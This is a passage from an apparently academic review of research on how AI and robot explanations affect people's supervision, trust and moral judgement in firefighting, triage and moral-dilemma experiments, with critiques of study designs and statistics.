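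To separate the effect of new facts from the effect of layout, a study could show consequences side by side to half of the people who receive them, and show the other half the same sentences in a single paragraph. More takeovers with the side-by-side version would suggest that the comparison itself matters.

The most important addition would be a direct measure of moral awareness. At a few random decisions, the simulation would pause after the display had appeared but before the participant could act. The screen would go blank and the participant would answer an open question such as "What matters in this decision, and why?" The question must avoid words like "moral" and "responsible", which would give the answer away. Raters who did not know which display the person had seen would then score each answer on two points:

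- Does it mention the welfare, rights or values of other people?
- Does it indicate that the participant must answer for the result?

An answer such as "it's over the temperature limit" would score on neither point. "The victim might die" would score only on the first, and "if I leave this and he dies, that's on me" would score on both. People might repeat words from the consequence list without thinking about them, so the raters should give less credit for copied phrases than for people or harms that the list did not mention. Asking the question could also make people more aware. A random half of the participants should therefore do the task without pauses for the question. If they take over fewer decisions than the other half, the question itself has had an effect.

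After answering, participants would rate how worried they felt, how confident they were of making a good decision, and which option they expected the robot to choose. These ratings would help identify people who took over because they were anxious, felt well informed, or disagreed with the robot.

The researchers should also score how well people distinguish weighty decisions from light ones. The standard measure in signal detection theory is

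d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of weighty decisions that people take over, F is the share of light decisions that they take over, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Three invented groups show why this is useful:

| Group | Weighty decisions taken over | Light decisions taken over | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Worried | 44% | 35% | 0.23 |
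| Discerning | 44% | 20% | 0.69 |

The worried and discerning groups take over the same share of weighty decisions, but the worried group is no better than the baseline at telling which decisions need a person. A higher d′ would not prove that moral awareness had increased, because better information about the fire could also raise it. Only a group that improved on both d′ and the open question would be good evidence for the whole chain.

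Such an experiment would need many more people than the original, whose 72 participants come to 24 per display with equal groups. For a score with one value per person, groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between two displays, which is a large effect. Detecting a difference of 0.4 would take about 98 people per display, or 588 in all. This would be a lot of work, since the original sessions were held in person and lasted about an hour each. A research group with less time could begin with the baseline, the consequence list and the practical comparison. Those three displays would be enough to find out whether people respond to the possible harm or would react the same way to a list about water and equipment.

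## Explanations under time pressure and in other forms

An explanation can affect a supervisor only if she has time to read it, which she may not have in a burning building or a crowded emergency department. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) examined this problem by asking seven health professionals in the Netherlands to triage simulated patients during a pandemic.

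### Triage with too few beds

Four of the seven experts had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. In each round, 16 patients arrived, and each had to go to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds, so some decisions were about who would get the last one. Delay also mattered morally, because patients got sicker while they waited. The experts rated the realism of the task and of its pressures at about 76 out of 100, though two thought patients arrived too quickly.

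Each participant first did a round alone, then worked with three agents in turn. Each agent followed a different team design pattern, a reusable description of how people and machines divide their work and communicate.

| Team design pattern | What the agent does | What the expert does | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends care for each patient | Makes every decision | Confidence, feature and contrastive |
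| Dynamic task allocation | Passes moral dilemmas to the expert and decides the rest | Decides the cases received and can override the allocation | Contrastive for the allocation, feature for the agent's own decisions |
| Supervised autonomy | Decides every case using priorities the expert set beforehand | Watches, and can change the priorities only for a later round | Feature |

A confidence explanation shows the agent's confidence in its advice, for example based on how often it was right in similar cases. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one decision over a particular alternative. If an expert was about to reject the agent's advice, the explanation could show why the agent recommended its option over the expert's. Such an explanation can be short because it needs only the reasons that separate two options, but the agent must identify which alternative the person has in mind.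 Those reasons can be features or consequences.

### What the experts skipped

The experts used the explanations only occasionally, mainly because of time pressure. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read", and another said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. With dynamic task allocation, two experts left patients to the agent without checking its reasons. Afterwards, all the experts called the explanations important.

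Skipping an explanation can be sensible when delay does harm. Suppose a patient arrives every 20 seconds and the expert needs 15 seconds to decide. If an explanation takes 10 seconds to read, she can read one for every other patient without a queue building up. She has to choose which explanations to read before she knows which are likely to reveal a mistake. The experts most often asked for an explanation when the agent disagreed with their own first opinion. This could catch some of the agent's errors, but not errors that the expert shared.

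There was plenty to catch. For dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy, the agent gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each characteristic that the expert had chosen to prioritise in a questionnaire. A patient with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care, and one with at least 1.5 went to the ward. Suppose an expert had given priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents:

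- A severely ill patient who is over 60, has no medical job and has no children scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and goes to the ward.
- A patient with average symptoms who fits all three priorities scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care.

An expert who meant her priorities only as tie-breakers would probably object to this, and a feature explanation could have alerted her. The agent passed cases to the expert only when two patients with equal scores needed the same last bed, so it would not have passed either case to her. Yet all the experts said they trusted the agent with the patients it did not pass to them. They generally felt they understood how it assigned patients, and one pointed out that its decisions were based on the expert's own values.

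Their trust in the advice-only agent was even less well founded. Its advice came from ten non-experts who had sorted the patients without any limit on beds, but many thought it represented what doctors in general would do. When it differed from their own opinion, they took this as a sign to change their decision. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. Confidence, feature and contrastive explanations might not have corrected this mistake, because it was about the source of the advice, not the reasons for it.

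### Survival statistics as an explanation

The advice-only agent also displayed each patient's chance of survival under each kind of care. The researchers did not present these statistics as an explanation, but when the dynamic task allocation agent left them out, five experts said they missed having them and had taken them for the agent's reasoning. The advice actually came from the non-experts' votes.

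A survival chance for each option is close to a consequence explanation with probabilities. The experts' reaction is therefore some evidence that professionals want to know the likely results of their options, even when they have no time for other explanations. However, a few numbers are quicker to read than a paragraph, so the experts might have been just as happy with a very short feature explanation. Nobody tested whether the statistics made them more aware of the moral side of a decision.

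People do not find every percentage helpful. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer short reasoning questions with advice from an agent that was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Each person saw one of seven forms of explanation or none. People who saw only the agent's probability for each answer rated its explanations lower than people who saw any of the other six forms did. A probable reason is that a confidence score describes the agent and not, as a survival chance does, what may happen to the patient.

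These ratings predicted behaviour poorly. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the forms in trust, accuracy, completion time, or how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The questions had no moral stakes, so the forms might still differ in a task like triage.

### Responsibility and delayed control

After each round with an agent, the triage experts rated how responsible they felt for the patients' well-being, from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.58 with the advice-only agent to 4.16 with dynamic task allocation. The drop is consistent with people feeling less responsible when an agent makes some of the decisions, but there were very few ratings. With the advice-only agent, four experts gave a 5 and three gave a 4. A technical problem kept one expert out of the dynamic task allocation round, and the published average and spread for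 the other six are consistent with two ratings of 5, three of 4 and one of 3. The total for those six therefore fell by only two or three points, which one or two people could account for.

All the experts liked being able to override the allocation, but most found it hard to keep an overview. Whenever the agent filled an intensive care bed, the expert had one fewer option, so several felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own.

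The experts felt least in control under supervised autonomy. They had set the agent's priorities by answering a questionnaire, but none of them felt that this had given them control, and they did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues think timing matters, because an override takes effect immediately, while a priority affects decisions made much later, which the expert may not connect with her answers.

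They suggest explaining the consequences of the control itself, for instance by simulating how the agent would behave under new priorities. This shows what a person's instruction to the agent would lead to, rather than the possible results of a rescue. In the scoring example, the expert would see the severely ill patient go to the ward in a simulation before the first real patient had arrived, when she could read the explanation without delaying anyone's care.

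### What seven experts can show

With only seven experts, the number who reported a reaction is weak evidence of how common it is in their profession. Even if they had been a random sample, a reaction reported by five of them would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited the experts through their own networks.

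The fixed order is a more serious problem for comparing the patterns, because every expert worked with the advice-only agent first and the most autonomous agent last. By the time they reached supervised autonomy, most had been through 48 patients. They might have been tired, bored with explanations, or practised enough not to need them. Any of these could have made them less interested in supervising, whatever the agent's autonomy. Having to think aloud as they worked probably added to the pressure.

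A study like this is more useful for finding problems than for measuring them. The researchers did not set out to test survival statistics as an explanation, and they learned how the experts had understood the statistics only because the interviews were open-ended. The study also shows that trained professionals can ignore explanations meant to protect them from overreliance and still call those explanations important afterwards. Larger experiments would be needed to measure how often this happens and to test whether a better design would prevent it.

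### Five student experiments

In June 2024, five bachelor students at Delft completed theses on the firefighting robot, supervised by two of the researchers behind the main experiment. These theses are student work, not peer-reviewed research, and most participants were young adults at or near university age. Each thesis compared two groups of 20 people. One group saw the robot's usual bars for feature contributions, and the other saw a changed display:

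- Pietroianu (2024), in *How Do Textual and Visual Explanations Affect Human Supervision and Trust in the Robot?*, presented the same contributions as text instead of bars.
- Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added a contrastive explanation. A program searched for the smallest set of changes to the situation that would have changed who decides. For a rescue rated 4.49 and a threshold of 4.2, one such change would be 36 minutes left before collapse instead of 30.
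- Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, gave global explanations, which are general rules about how the robot assigns decisions.
- Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, removed more detail from the text and the bars each time a kind of decision came up again.
- Negrila hid the bars until the participant pressed a button marked "Extra info".

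All five varied the form of a feature-contribution explanation or the information around it. None tested consequence explanations or measured moral awareness. Three of the theses report averages for both groups:

| Measure | Usual bars | Text | Contrastive added | Increasingly abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.89 | 5.82 | 5.53 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.73 | 5.39 | 5.73 |
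| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 4.08 | 3.59 | 3.82 |
| Allocations overridden | 6% | 8% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The figures for the usual bars match so closely across these theses that they almost certainly come from the same 20 people. Pietroianu also mentions collecting these figures first for use in other studies. If all five theses shared this group, they had about 120 participants in total, not 200, and their results are not independent. If those 20 people were unusually distrustful, every new display would look good by comparison.

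One person can also noticeably change the average in a group this small. Ibanez reports an average moral trust of 5.32 for the usual-bars group, which is exactly what results from leaving out one participant who scored zero. With that participant included, the average is 5.05. That person may have marked every moral word as not fitting a robot, which is different from finding the robot immoral.

### Contrastive explanations and text

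Wu reports that contrastive explanations significantly increased trust in the robot's competence (capacity trust, p = 0.029) but not moral trust (p = 0.55). The first result appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.06 for both capacity trust and satisfaction with the explanations, which was lower when they were contrastive. The thesis reports p = 0.97 for satisfaction because Wu had predicted an increase. The evidence that contrastive explanations increased capacity trust is therefore about as strong as the evidence that they reduced satisfaction.

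People who saw contrastive explanations also overrode the robot less often, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, it isn't necessarily an improvement, because an officer who learns that six more minutes would have changed the allocation understands the robot's rule better but doesn't learn whether the threshold is right. With consequence explanations, by contrast, Verhagen and colleagues found more takeovers.

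The text group had the highest capacity trust, but Pietroianu did not test whether the differences in outcomes were statistically significant. A simple test on the averages gives p ≈ 0.02 for capacity trust. However, the groups differed before they met the robot. Of the 20 people who read text, 13 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with one of the 20 who saw bars. The text group was also more inclined to trust technology in general. Pietroianu acknowledges that either difference could have affected the results.

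The thesis also concludes that text made people more engaged, because they intervened 1.1 times on average instead of 0.8. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.46), and at least half of each group never intervened.

### What the null results mean

Ibanez, Pandeva and Negrila found no significant differences in trust, satisfaction or how often people overrode the robot. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 points on the capacity trust scale. It would fail to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, about two times out of three.

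A fire brigade needs to know whether it can shorten explanations without making them worse. In Ibanez's experiment, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 0.07 points lower with the increasingly abstract explanations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of almost half a point to a gain of about a third of a point. The brigade therefore cannot conclude that shorter explanations are just as good. To show that, it would have to decide how large a loss it could accept, then test enough people to rule out a larger one.

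Trust was already high, as in the main experiment, so a new display may have had little room to raise it. Ibanez and Pandeva both suggest that the robot's reliable behaviour may have mattered more for trust than what it displayed.

The content of the global explanations may be another reason for Pandeva's null result. Pandeva ran every possible combination of feature values through the robot's formulas and counted how often the rating exceeded the threshold. One message gives the rescue decision to the participant and adds that, in a hot building with the victim far from the fire source, the rating exceeds the threshold in 30.77 per cent of cases. A participant could reasonably wonder why the robot had handed over the decision when the rating does not exceed the threshold in most such cases.

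The percentage is also misleading because it counts hot buildings with two hours left as often as hot buildings about to collapse. It can therefore be correct across all conceivable fires but wrong for the fire an officer is facing. In the later experiment, the building became hot with 50 minutes left. If the same formula, threshold of 4.2 and timing applied here, the rating would exceed the threshold for about 45 of those 50 minutes, or roughly 90 per cent of the time.

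### Form, timing and workload

The triage experts wanted visual explanations because text took too long, while Pietroianu's participants gave higher ratings to a robot that explained itself in text. The difference in education may explain this, but so may the pace of the tasks. The firefighting robot's messages said people could take as much time as they needed, although the task had a time limit. In the triage task, any delay left someone without care for longer. Text might work well for an officer planning the next hour but badly for one who has to decide at once.

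The effect of an explanation can also depend on when researchers measure it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained it. Measuring trust only straight after the refusal would have missed this benefit. Verhagen and colleagues measured trust only at the end of each task, so they could have missed a brief effect of consequence explanations.

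Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, studied simple scenarios in which a robot folded or moved clothes and sometimes made mistakes. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations after a change of plan. This suggests keeping routine explanations brief and giving more detail when something unexpected happens, though these tasks involve little moral judgement, so the finding may not apply to moral decisions.

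Van der Waa and colleagues recommend that agents monitor a person's workload and adapt their explanations to it. An overloaded officer would benefit from a shorter message, but she is also more likely to miss a decision she should take over. An agent that always cuts detail when she is busy could therefore withhold a warning when she most needs it. The agent would need to shorten explanations less for decisions with more moral weight, and it might rate that weight incorrectly.

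Giving people explanations only on request avoids some of the clutter, but it relies on them to notice when they need one. In Negrila's experiment, how often people asked for explanations was only weakly related to their trust and satisfaction. A request button also lets researchers record who opened an explanation and when.

Time pressure might weaken consequence explanations more than feature bars, because an officer can spot the longest bar at a glance but has to read a list of consequences line by line. If she has three seconds, she may read only the first line. If that line says the victim could die without help, she may send the crew in before she reads the line about the building collapsing.

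## Whether explanations inform moral judgement or steer it

If a fire officer acts on the first line of a consequence list without reading the rest, the explanation may change her decision without improving it. Moral decisions rarely have an agreed right answer, so researchers can't simply count correct judgements, but they can check whether judgements depend on something that should not matter, such as which of two opposite recommendations a person received. If many people change their decisions to follow advice to send the crew in, and many others facing the same fire change theirs to follow advice to hold it back, at most one of those changes can be an improvement.

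Most of this research is about advisers that recommend an answer, whereas the firefighting robot's displays recommended neither option. The research is still relevant because some of it separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the reasons for it.

### Advice with and without arguments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some read only a one-sentence recommendation, while others also read an argument for it. All the advice came from ChatGPT, but the researchers told only some participants this and attributed it to a "moral advisor" for the rest. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people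 who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice.

| Adviser and form of advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, but adding an argument made no significant difference. With roughly 170 people in each group that ChatGPT advised to push, the results are compatible with its argument persuading about two more people in every 100, or putting off as many as 16.

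No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment can't show how much each recommendation changed people's judgements. Most people in other studies think pushing is wrong, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect. Leaving out participants who misremembered the advice probably makes its influence look greater, since people who barely noticed it are unlikely to have followed it.

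ChatGPT had itself produced both recommendations, in reply to different wordings of the same question. An earlier study, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), had found that its moral advice was highly inconsistent, yet influenced even people who knew it came from a chatbot. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes later experiments in which language models gave different moral answers to logically equivalent wordings of a dilemma, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. People who follow such advice could therefore judge less consistently than they would on their own.

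People are also poor at noticing this influence. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80 per cent of participants in the 2023 study said the advice had not affected their answers. But the answers they thought they would have given without it still tended to agree with the advice they had read. Participants in the firefighting interviews may also not have known what influenced them, so the reasons they gave for takeovers call for caution.

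Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and justify doing so afterwards. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who believed it came from a moral advisor rated the same advice 3.79. The ChatGPT group also gave its advisor less moral authority, so the researchers think these people compensated by finding the advice more plausible. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not measure whether advice relieved anyone's discomfort. A later version of the paper, *Justification optional*, is more cautious and says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

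### Deferring to advice or weighing its reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish deferring to an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. A person defers when she adopts a judgement because the adviser recommended it, and weighs reasons when she considers them herself and changes her mind because she finds them good. People can do both at once, but Landes and colleagues argue that deference contributes less to moral understanding than weighing reasons does. An officer who only defers may struggle to explain why she sent the crew in.

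In one of their experiments, 663 people in the UK faced everyday dilemmas. For example, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a way to sell it online for $300. An AI adviser always recommended the selfish option. It gave some people good reasons, others only a neutral restatement of the situation, and others absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

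The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.94 points towards the selfish option on the response scale. With good reasons, the shift was about 10 points, judging by the published averages, but this was not significantly different from the shift without reasons. Absurd reasons moved people 6.93 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice unless something about it looks obviously wrong. But the experiment could have missed a small additional effect of good reasons, and the researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would move people the other way.

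Their other experiments gave similar results. People rated a human adviser as more trustworthy than an AI but followed both equally. They trusted an AI less when it had given poor advice on earlier questions, but its next recommendation was about as persuasive as that of an AI with a good record. A supervisor's low opinion of a robot may therefore protect her from its influence less than one would expect.

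### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did make a difference. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave wrong answers to see whether the one real participant would go along. The researchers assigned 165 people to four groups, and everyone judged 18 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against generally accepted morality.

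One group heard these answers from six actors on a video call. A second heard recordings in a robotic voice that they thought was an AI. A third heard the same recordings with one or two sentences of ethical reasoning added, and a control group heard no answers. The researchers measured conformity as the average distance from a set of reference answers, so a lower score means more conformity.

| Source of the answers | Average score |
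|---|---|
| AI without reasoning | 1.56 |
| AI with reasoning | 1.23 |
| Human majority | 1.12 |

The difference between the two AI groups was large (0.80 standard deviations, p = 0.001). The influence of the AI with reasoning did not differ significantly from that of the human majority, but with only about 41 people in each group, the results do not rule out a difference as large as the one between the two AI groups.

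Participants also wrote their answers privately. In the human-majority group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI with reasoning and 0.8 per cent for the AI without it. So people who agreed with the reasoning AI seem to have meant it, while many in the human-majority group seem to have agreed only out of politeness. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the AI's influence might last, but they did not retest participants later.

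The paper is unclear about which way people's judgements moved. Its reference answers come from the control group, which heard no outside opinion, yet it counts closeness to those answers as conformity. That would make sense only if the reference answers were really the scripted ones. The paper also calls the scripted answers deontological (based on duties and rules rather than results). But one of its sample messages favours an option because it "preserves more lives", and according to its discussion, the AI's reasoning pushed people towards utilitarian choices.

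Landes and colleagues found that people reject advice that looks wrong, which may help explain the effect, if it is real. An answer that contradicts ordinary morality looks like a mistake when it comes without a reason, and several people in the plain AI group said in interviews that the AI needed more training. A sentence about an ethical principle may have removed that suspicion. Reasons would then be most persuasive when the recommendation alone would look wrong, which is also when an officer most needs to be suspicious of it.

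### Cadets with two opposite recommendations

Lengthy experience with an adviser does not seem to make people immune to this influence. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser on simulated command exercises for three months. For 41 of them the adviser was a humanoid robot, and for 21 it was a human. Each cadet then chose between five ways to distribute deaths in an imaginary war:

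| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in all (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | About 6 |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | About 6 |
| 3 | Losses shared | Losses shared | About 5 |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | About 5 |
| 5 | All live | All die | About 4 |

The cadets first chose alone. They chose again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favours option 5, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1. Neither recommendation added any facts.

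After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again after the second recommendation, and 16 ended up with their original answers. Almost the same proportion changed their answers after the first recommendation with a robot adviser as with a human one, but with so few cadets, the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction.

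Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The advice also came in the same order for everyone, so the second recommendation may have been effective because it came last. It may also have been effective because it was closer to what most cadets had originally thought. About a third of the cadets became more protective of civilians by the end, and only one became less protective.

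The cadets' reasons changed along with their choices. In the robot group, 49 per cent gave utilitarian reasons after the first recommendation and 22 per cent after the second, while the share who mentioned a duty to protect civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Perhaps each recommendation reminded cadets of a real moral consideration they had neglected, or perhaps they found reasons to fit an answer they had already accepted. Some cadets resisted, including one who wrote after the first recommendation that "civilians still should not die in military engagement".

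Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values at the same time. This would at least prevent one message from having more influence because it came last, but they did not test such a display.

### Justifying what a robot does

Reasons can also change how people judge the robot. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* distinguishes a mere explanation, which gives the reason a robot acted, from a justification, which also gives the norms and values the action upheld. In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed with what it had done.

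Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, describe a similar finding from 2023 by Malle and Phillips, who studied dilemmas in which a robot may break a norm whether or not it acts. Justifications based on moral principles preserved trust and reduced blame, but correct causal explanations did not.

A feature-contribution explanation is a mere explanation in this sense, because the temperature raises a rating but does not make any decision right. A consequence explanation is closer to a justification because it includes the victim's life and the crew's safety, but it gives no principle for choosing between them.

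Restoring trust after a disagreement is useful for a robot that operates among people, but it may be harmful when a person has to supervise the robot. If the robot makes a rescue decision itself and the officer thinks it was wrong, a good justification may lead her to blame the robot less and leave it the next decision too. That is reasonable if the justification shows that the robot usually decides well, but it is overreliance if the justification is only well worded. For the firefighting robot's allocations, a justification would also not be faithful, because a formula and a threshold determine them.

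Reasons can also improve people's opinion of an adviser without changing their choices. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, an argument raised the plausibility rating of ChatGPT's advice from 3.29 to 3.95 but did not make people follow the advice more often. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, the adviser with good reasons got the highest ratings for trustworthiness and quality. Asking people how convincing an explanation was can therefore mislead about how it affected their judgement.

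### Moral and practical grounds for refusing

When a robot has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse a request, its designers have to decide which one it gives. In a study presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Hanson and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone asks a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. For each of three requests, participants watched the robot refuse in four ways and chose the refusal they preferred.

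| Content of the refusal | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral and practical reasons | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| Practical reason only | 13 | 4% |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason. Preferences hardly changed with how harmful the request was or how difficult the action would be for the robot. People who wanted only the moral reason often thought the practical one weakened it. One wrote of the robot, "Its ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted both reasons so that users would understand what the robot could do.

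A refusal on practical grounds alone may suggest that the robot would have obeyed if it could. Similarly, if an explanation of a rescue decision mentioned only heat and time, the officer might wrongly think that only practical difficulty had counted against the rescue. However, the study measured which refusals people preferred, not whether hearing them raised moral awareness. Participants already knew what the robot could do and generally thought that every request was wrong. An officer facing a real dilemma knows less about the robot and may have no clearly wrong option to reject.

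### Fairness and visible features

A feature-contribution explanation can expose a model's bias and so give people a moral reason to overrule it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, people trusted biased models less when they understood them better. Venerina and colleagues cite 2019 work by Dodge and others as evidence that explanations can reduce trust when they reveal reasoning that conflicts with human values.

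People are probably most likely to override a recommendation when the explanation shows that it relied on a sensitive feature that also seems irrelevant. A loan officer may object to a large contribution from marital status but accept one from household size, because household size seems relevant to whether someone can afford the repayments, even if it is mostly a proxy for marital status.

Even when someone overrides a model because of a real bias, the override may not correct an error. Suppose a bank's model recommends rejecting 20 loan applicants, and the explanation for each shows a long bar for marital status. A loan officer objects and accepts all 20. If 15 of them would repay, she corrects 15 mistakes and makes five new ones, but if only five would repay, those numbers are reversed. The bars could look the same in both cases, because they show how much each feature contributed to the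 prediction, not whether the prediction was correct. Overriding all such recommendations makes the decisions more accurate only if more than half of the recommendations were wrong.

Fairness matters as well as accuracy. Rejecting someone because of her marital status can wrong her even if she would not have repaid the loan. Overriding such a rejection can therefore be fair to the applicant even if she later defaults. To find out whether a display improves moral decisions, researchers would need to report how many errors people make, how those errors are distributed across groups, and whether anyone lost out for a reason that should not have counted.

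A display can also make people more confident without improving their performance, as in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Hanson and colleagues mention Schoeffer's argument that combining several explanations can make a system seem fairer and more trustworthy. If the system's decisions stay the same, this improves only people's impression of it. An officer who sees no bar for the victim's age might similarly conclude that the robot's rating is fair, although she learns nothing from the missing bar about the features the robot does use.

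The firefighting experiment could not test whether a sensitive feature prompts people to intervene, because none of the robot's formulas used one.

### Whether outcome lists favour utilitarian choices

A different objection to consequence explanations is that they steer people towards utilitarian choices. When the officer sees a list of possible deaths and injuries, it is easy to compare the totals and overlook a right or a promise that doesn't change them. Verhagen and colleagues had expected such lists to work partly because they fit utilitarianism.

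A count of survivors can omit something people care about. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, participants considering a rescue dilemma judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent accident victim than when it saved two people who had caused the accident. A list that gave only the number of survivors would make the second choice look better. People could consider whether blame matters only if the list also included who caused the accident. The result shows only what people think, and one can argue that rescuers should ignore blame.

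Even someone who cares only about outcomes has to decide which ones to list. Take fire B again, where sending the crew in makes the victim slightly more likely to survive but could kill both firefighters. If the victim's survival and the crew's are independent, four accurate measures give different impressions:

| Measure | Send the crew in | Hold the crew back | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
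| Chance that the victim dies | 85% | 90% | Send in |
| Chance that anyone dies | 86.5% | 90% | Send in |
| Expected deaths | 1.05 | 0.90 | Hold back |
| Chance that the crew dies | 10% | 0% | Hold back |

A designer who showed the officer only one of these numbers would largely make the decision for them, without stating anything false. The adviser's two recommendations to the cadets differed in much the same way, since one was about total deaths and the other about civilian deaths. Many cadets changed their answers when the adviser switched from one to the other.

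Defenders of consequence explanations can reply that listing the good and bad results of both options, without a recommendation, leaves the choice open. The experiments on advice give this some support. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation influenced people about as much as one with good reasons, so leaving out the recommendation should remove much of the pressure. But neither tested reasons without a recommendation. The backlash against absurd reasons also shows that the content of reasons can affect people's judgements, even if it did so by discrediting the adviser.

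Two-sided lists can still favour one option. A designer can give one side more lines, describe its results more vividly or put it first, where a hurried officer will read it. The designer can also leave the same consideration out of both sides, such as a firefighter's refusal to go in.

The cadet study is also some evidence against the idea that describing outcomes makes people reason like utilitarians. The second recommendation was also about an outcome, fewer civilian deaths, but more cadets wrote about soldiers' duties and protecting innocent people after seeing it. Listing results separately for each group that would suffer them may remind people of duties they would overlook in a single total. The fire officer might likewise think about what she owes the crew when she sees its risk on a separate line. However, the cadets were following a recommendation, so their answers can't show how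 they would have responded to a neutral list.

The three groups in the firefighting experiment had similar utilitarian attitudes on average, but Verhagen and colleagues do not report testing whether these attitudes changed the effect of the explanations. The lists could have prompted takeovers mainly among people who already judged actions by their results, and the group averages would not reveal this.

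Takeovers cannot show whether there is a utilitarian bias either, because they don't reveal which option the participant chose. A participant who took over could have sent the crew in to save a life, or held it back because she felt she had no right to risk the crew's lives. To test for the bias, researchers would have to compare the options each group chose in the same fires. They should include fires where the option with fewer expected deaths also breaks a promise or overrides someone's refusal, since otherwise a utilitarian and a person who cares about duties might make the same choice.

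## Choosing an explanation for a high-stakes moral task

A designer can choose an explanation by asking what the user needs to know. An officer deciding about a rescue needs to know what may happen to the victim and the crew, while someone reviewing a year of the robot's ratings needs to know which features produced them. No experiment has compared the two kinds of explanation across several moral tasks, so the procedure below is based partly on reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

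### A procedure in order

Start with the person's task, because it determines the question that an explanation has to answer.

| Task | Question it raises | Explanation that fits | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a case | What may happen under each option? | Consequences of each option | Argument |
| Allocate decisions, for example by setting the robot's threshold | Why do situations get these ratings? | Feature contributions, with a list of the decisions that each threshold would hand over | Argument |
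| Supervise an agent's allocations | What may happen if I don't step in? | The agent's intended choice and the consequences of each option | One experiment for more takeovers, but not for better ones |
| Audit the agent | Is it biased? | Feature contributions over many cases, with error rates for each group | Experiments on noticing bias; argument for the error rates |

Three further questions can change this first choice.

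| Question | Answer | What to do | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good are the outcome forecasts? | Good enough to rank the options | Add probabilities with ranges | Argument |
| | Too poor to rank them | Describe outcomes without numbers and add feature contributions | Argument |
| How much time is there? | Seconds | Show a few numbers for each option | Interviews with seven triage experts |
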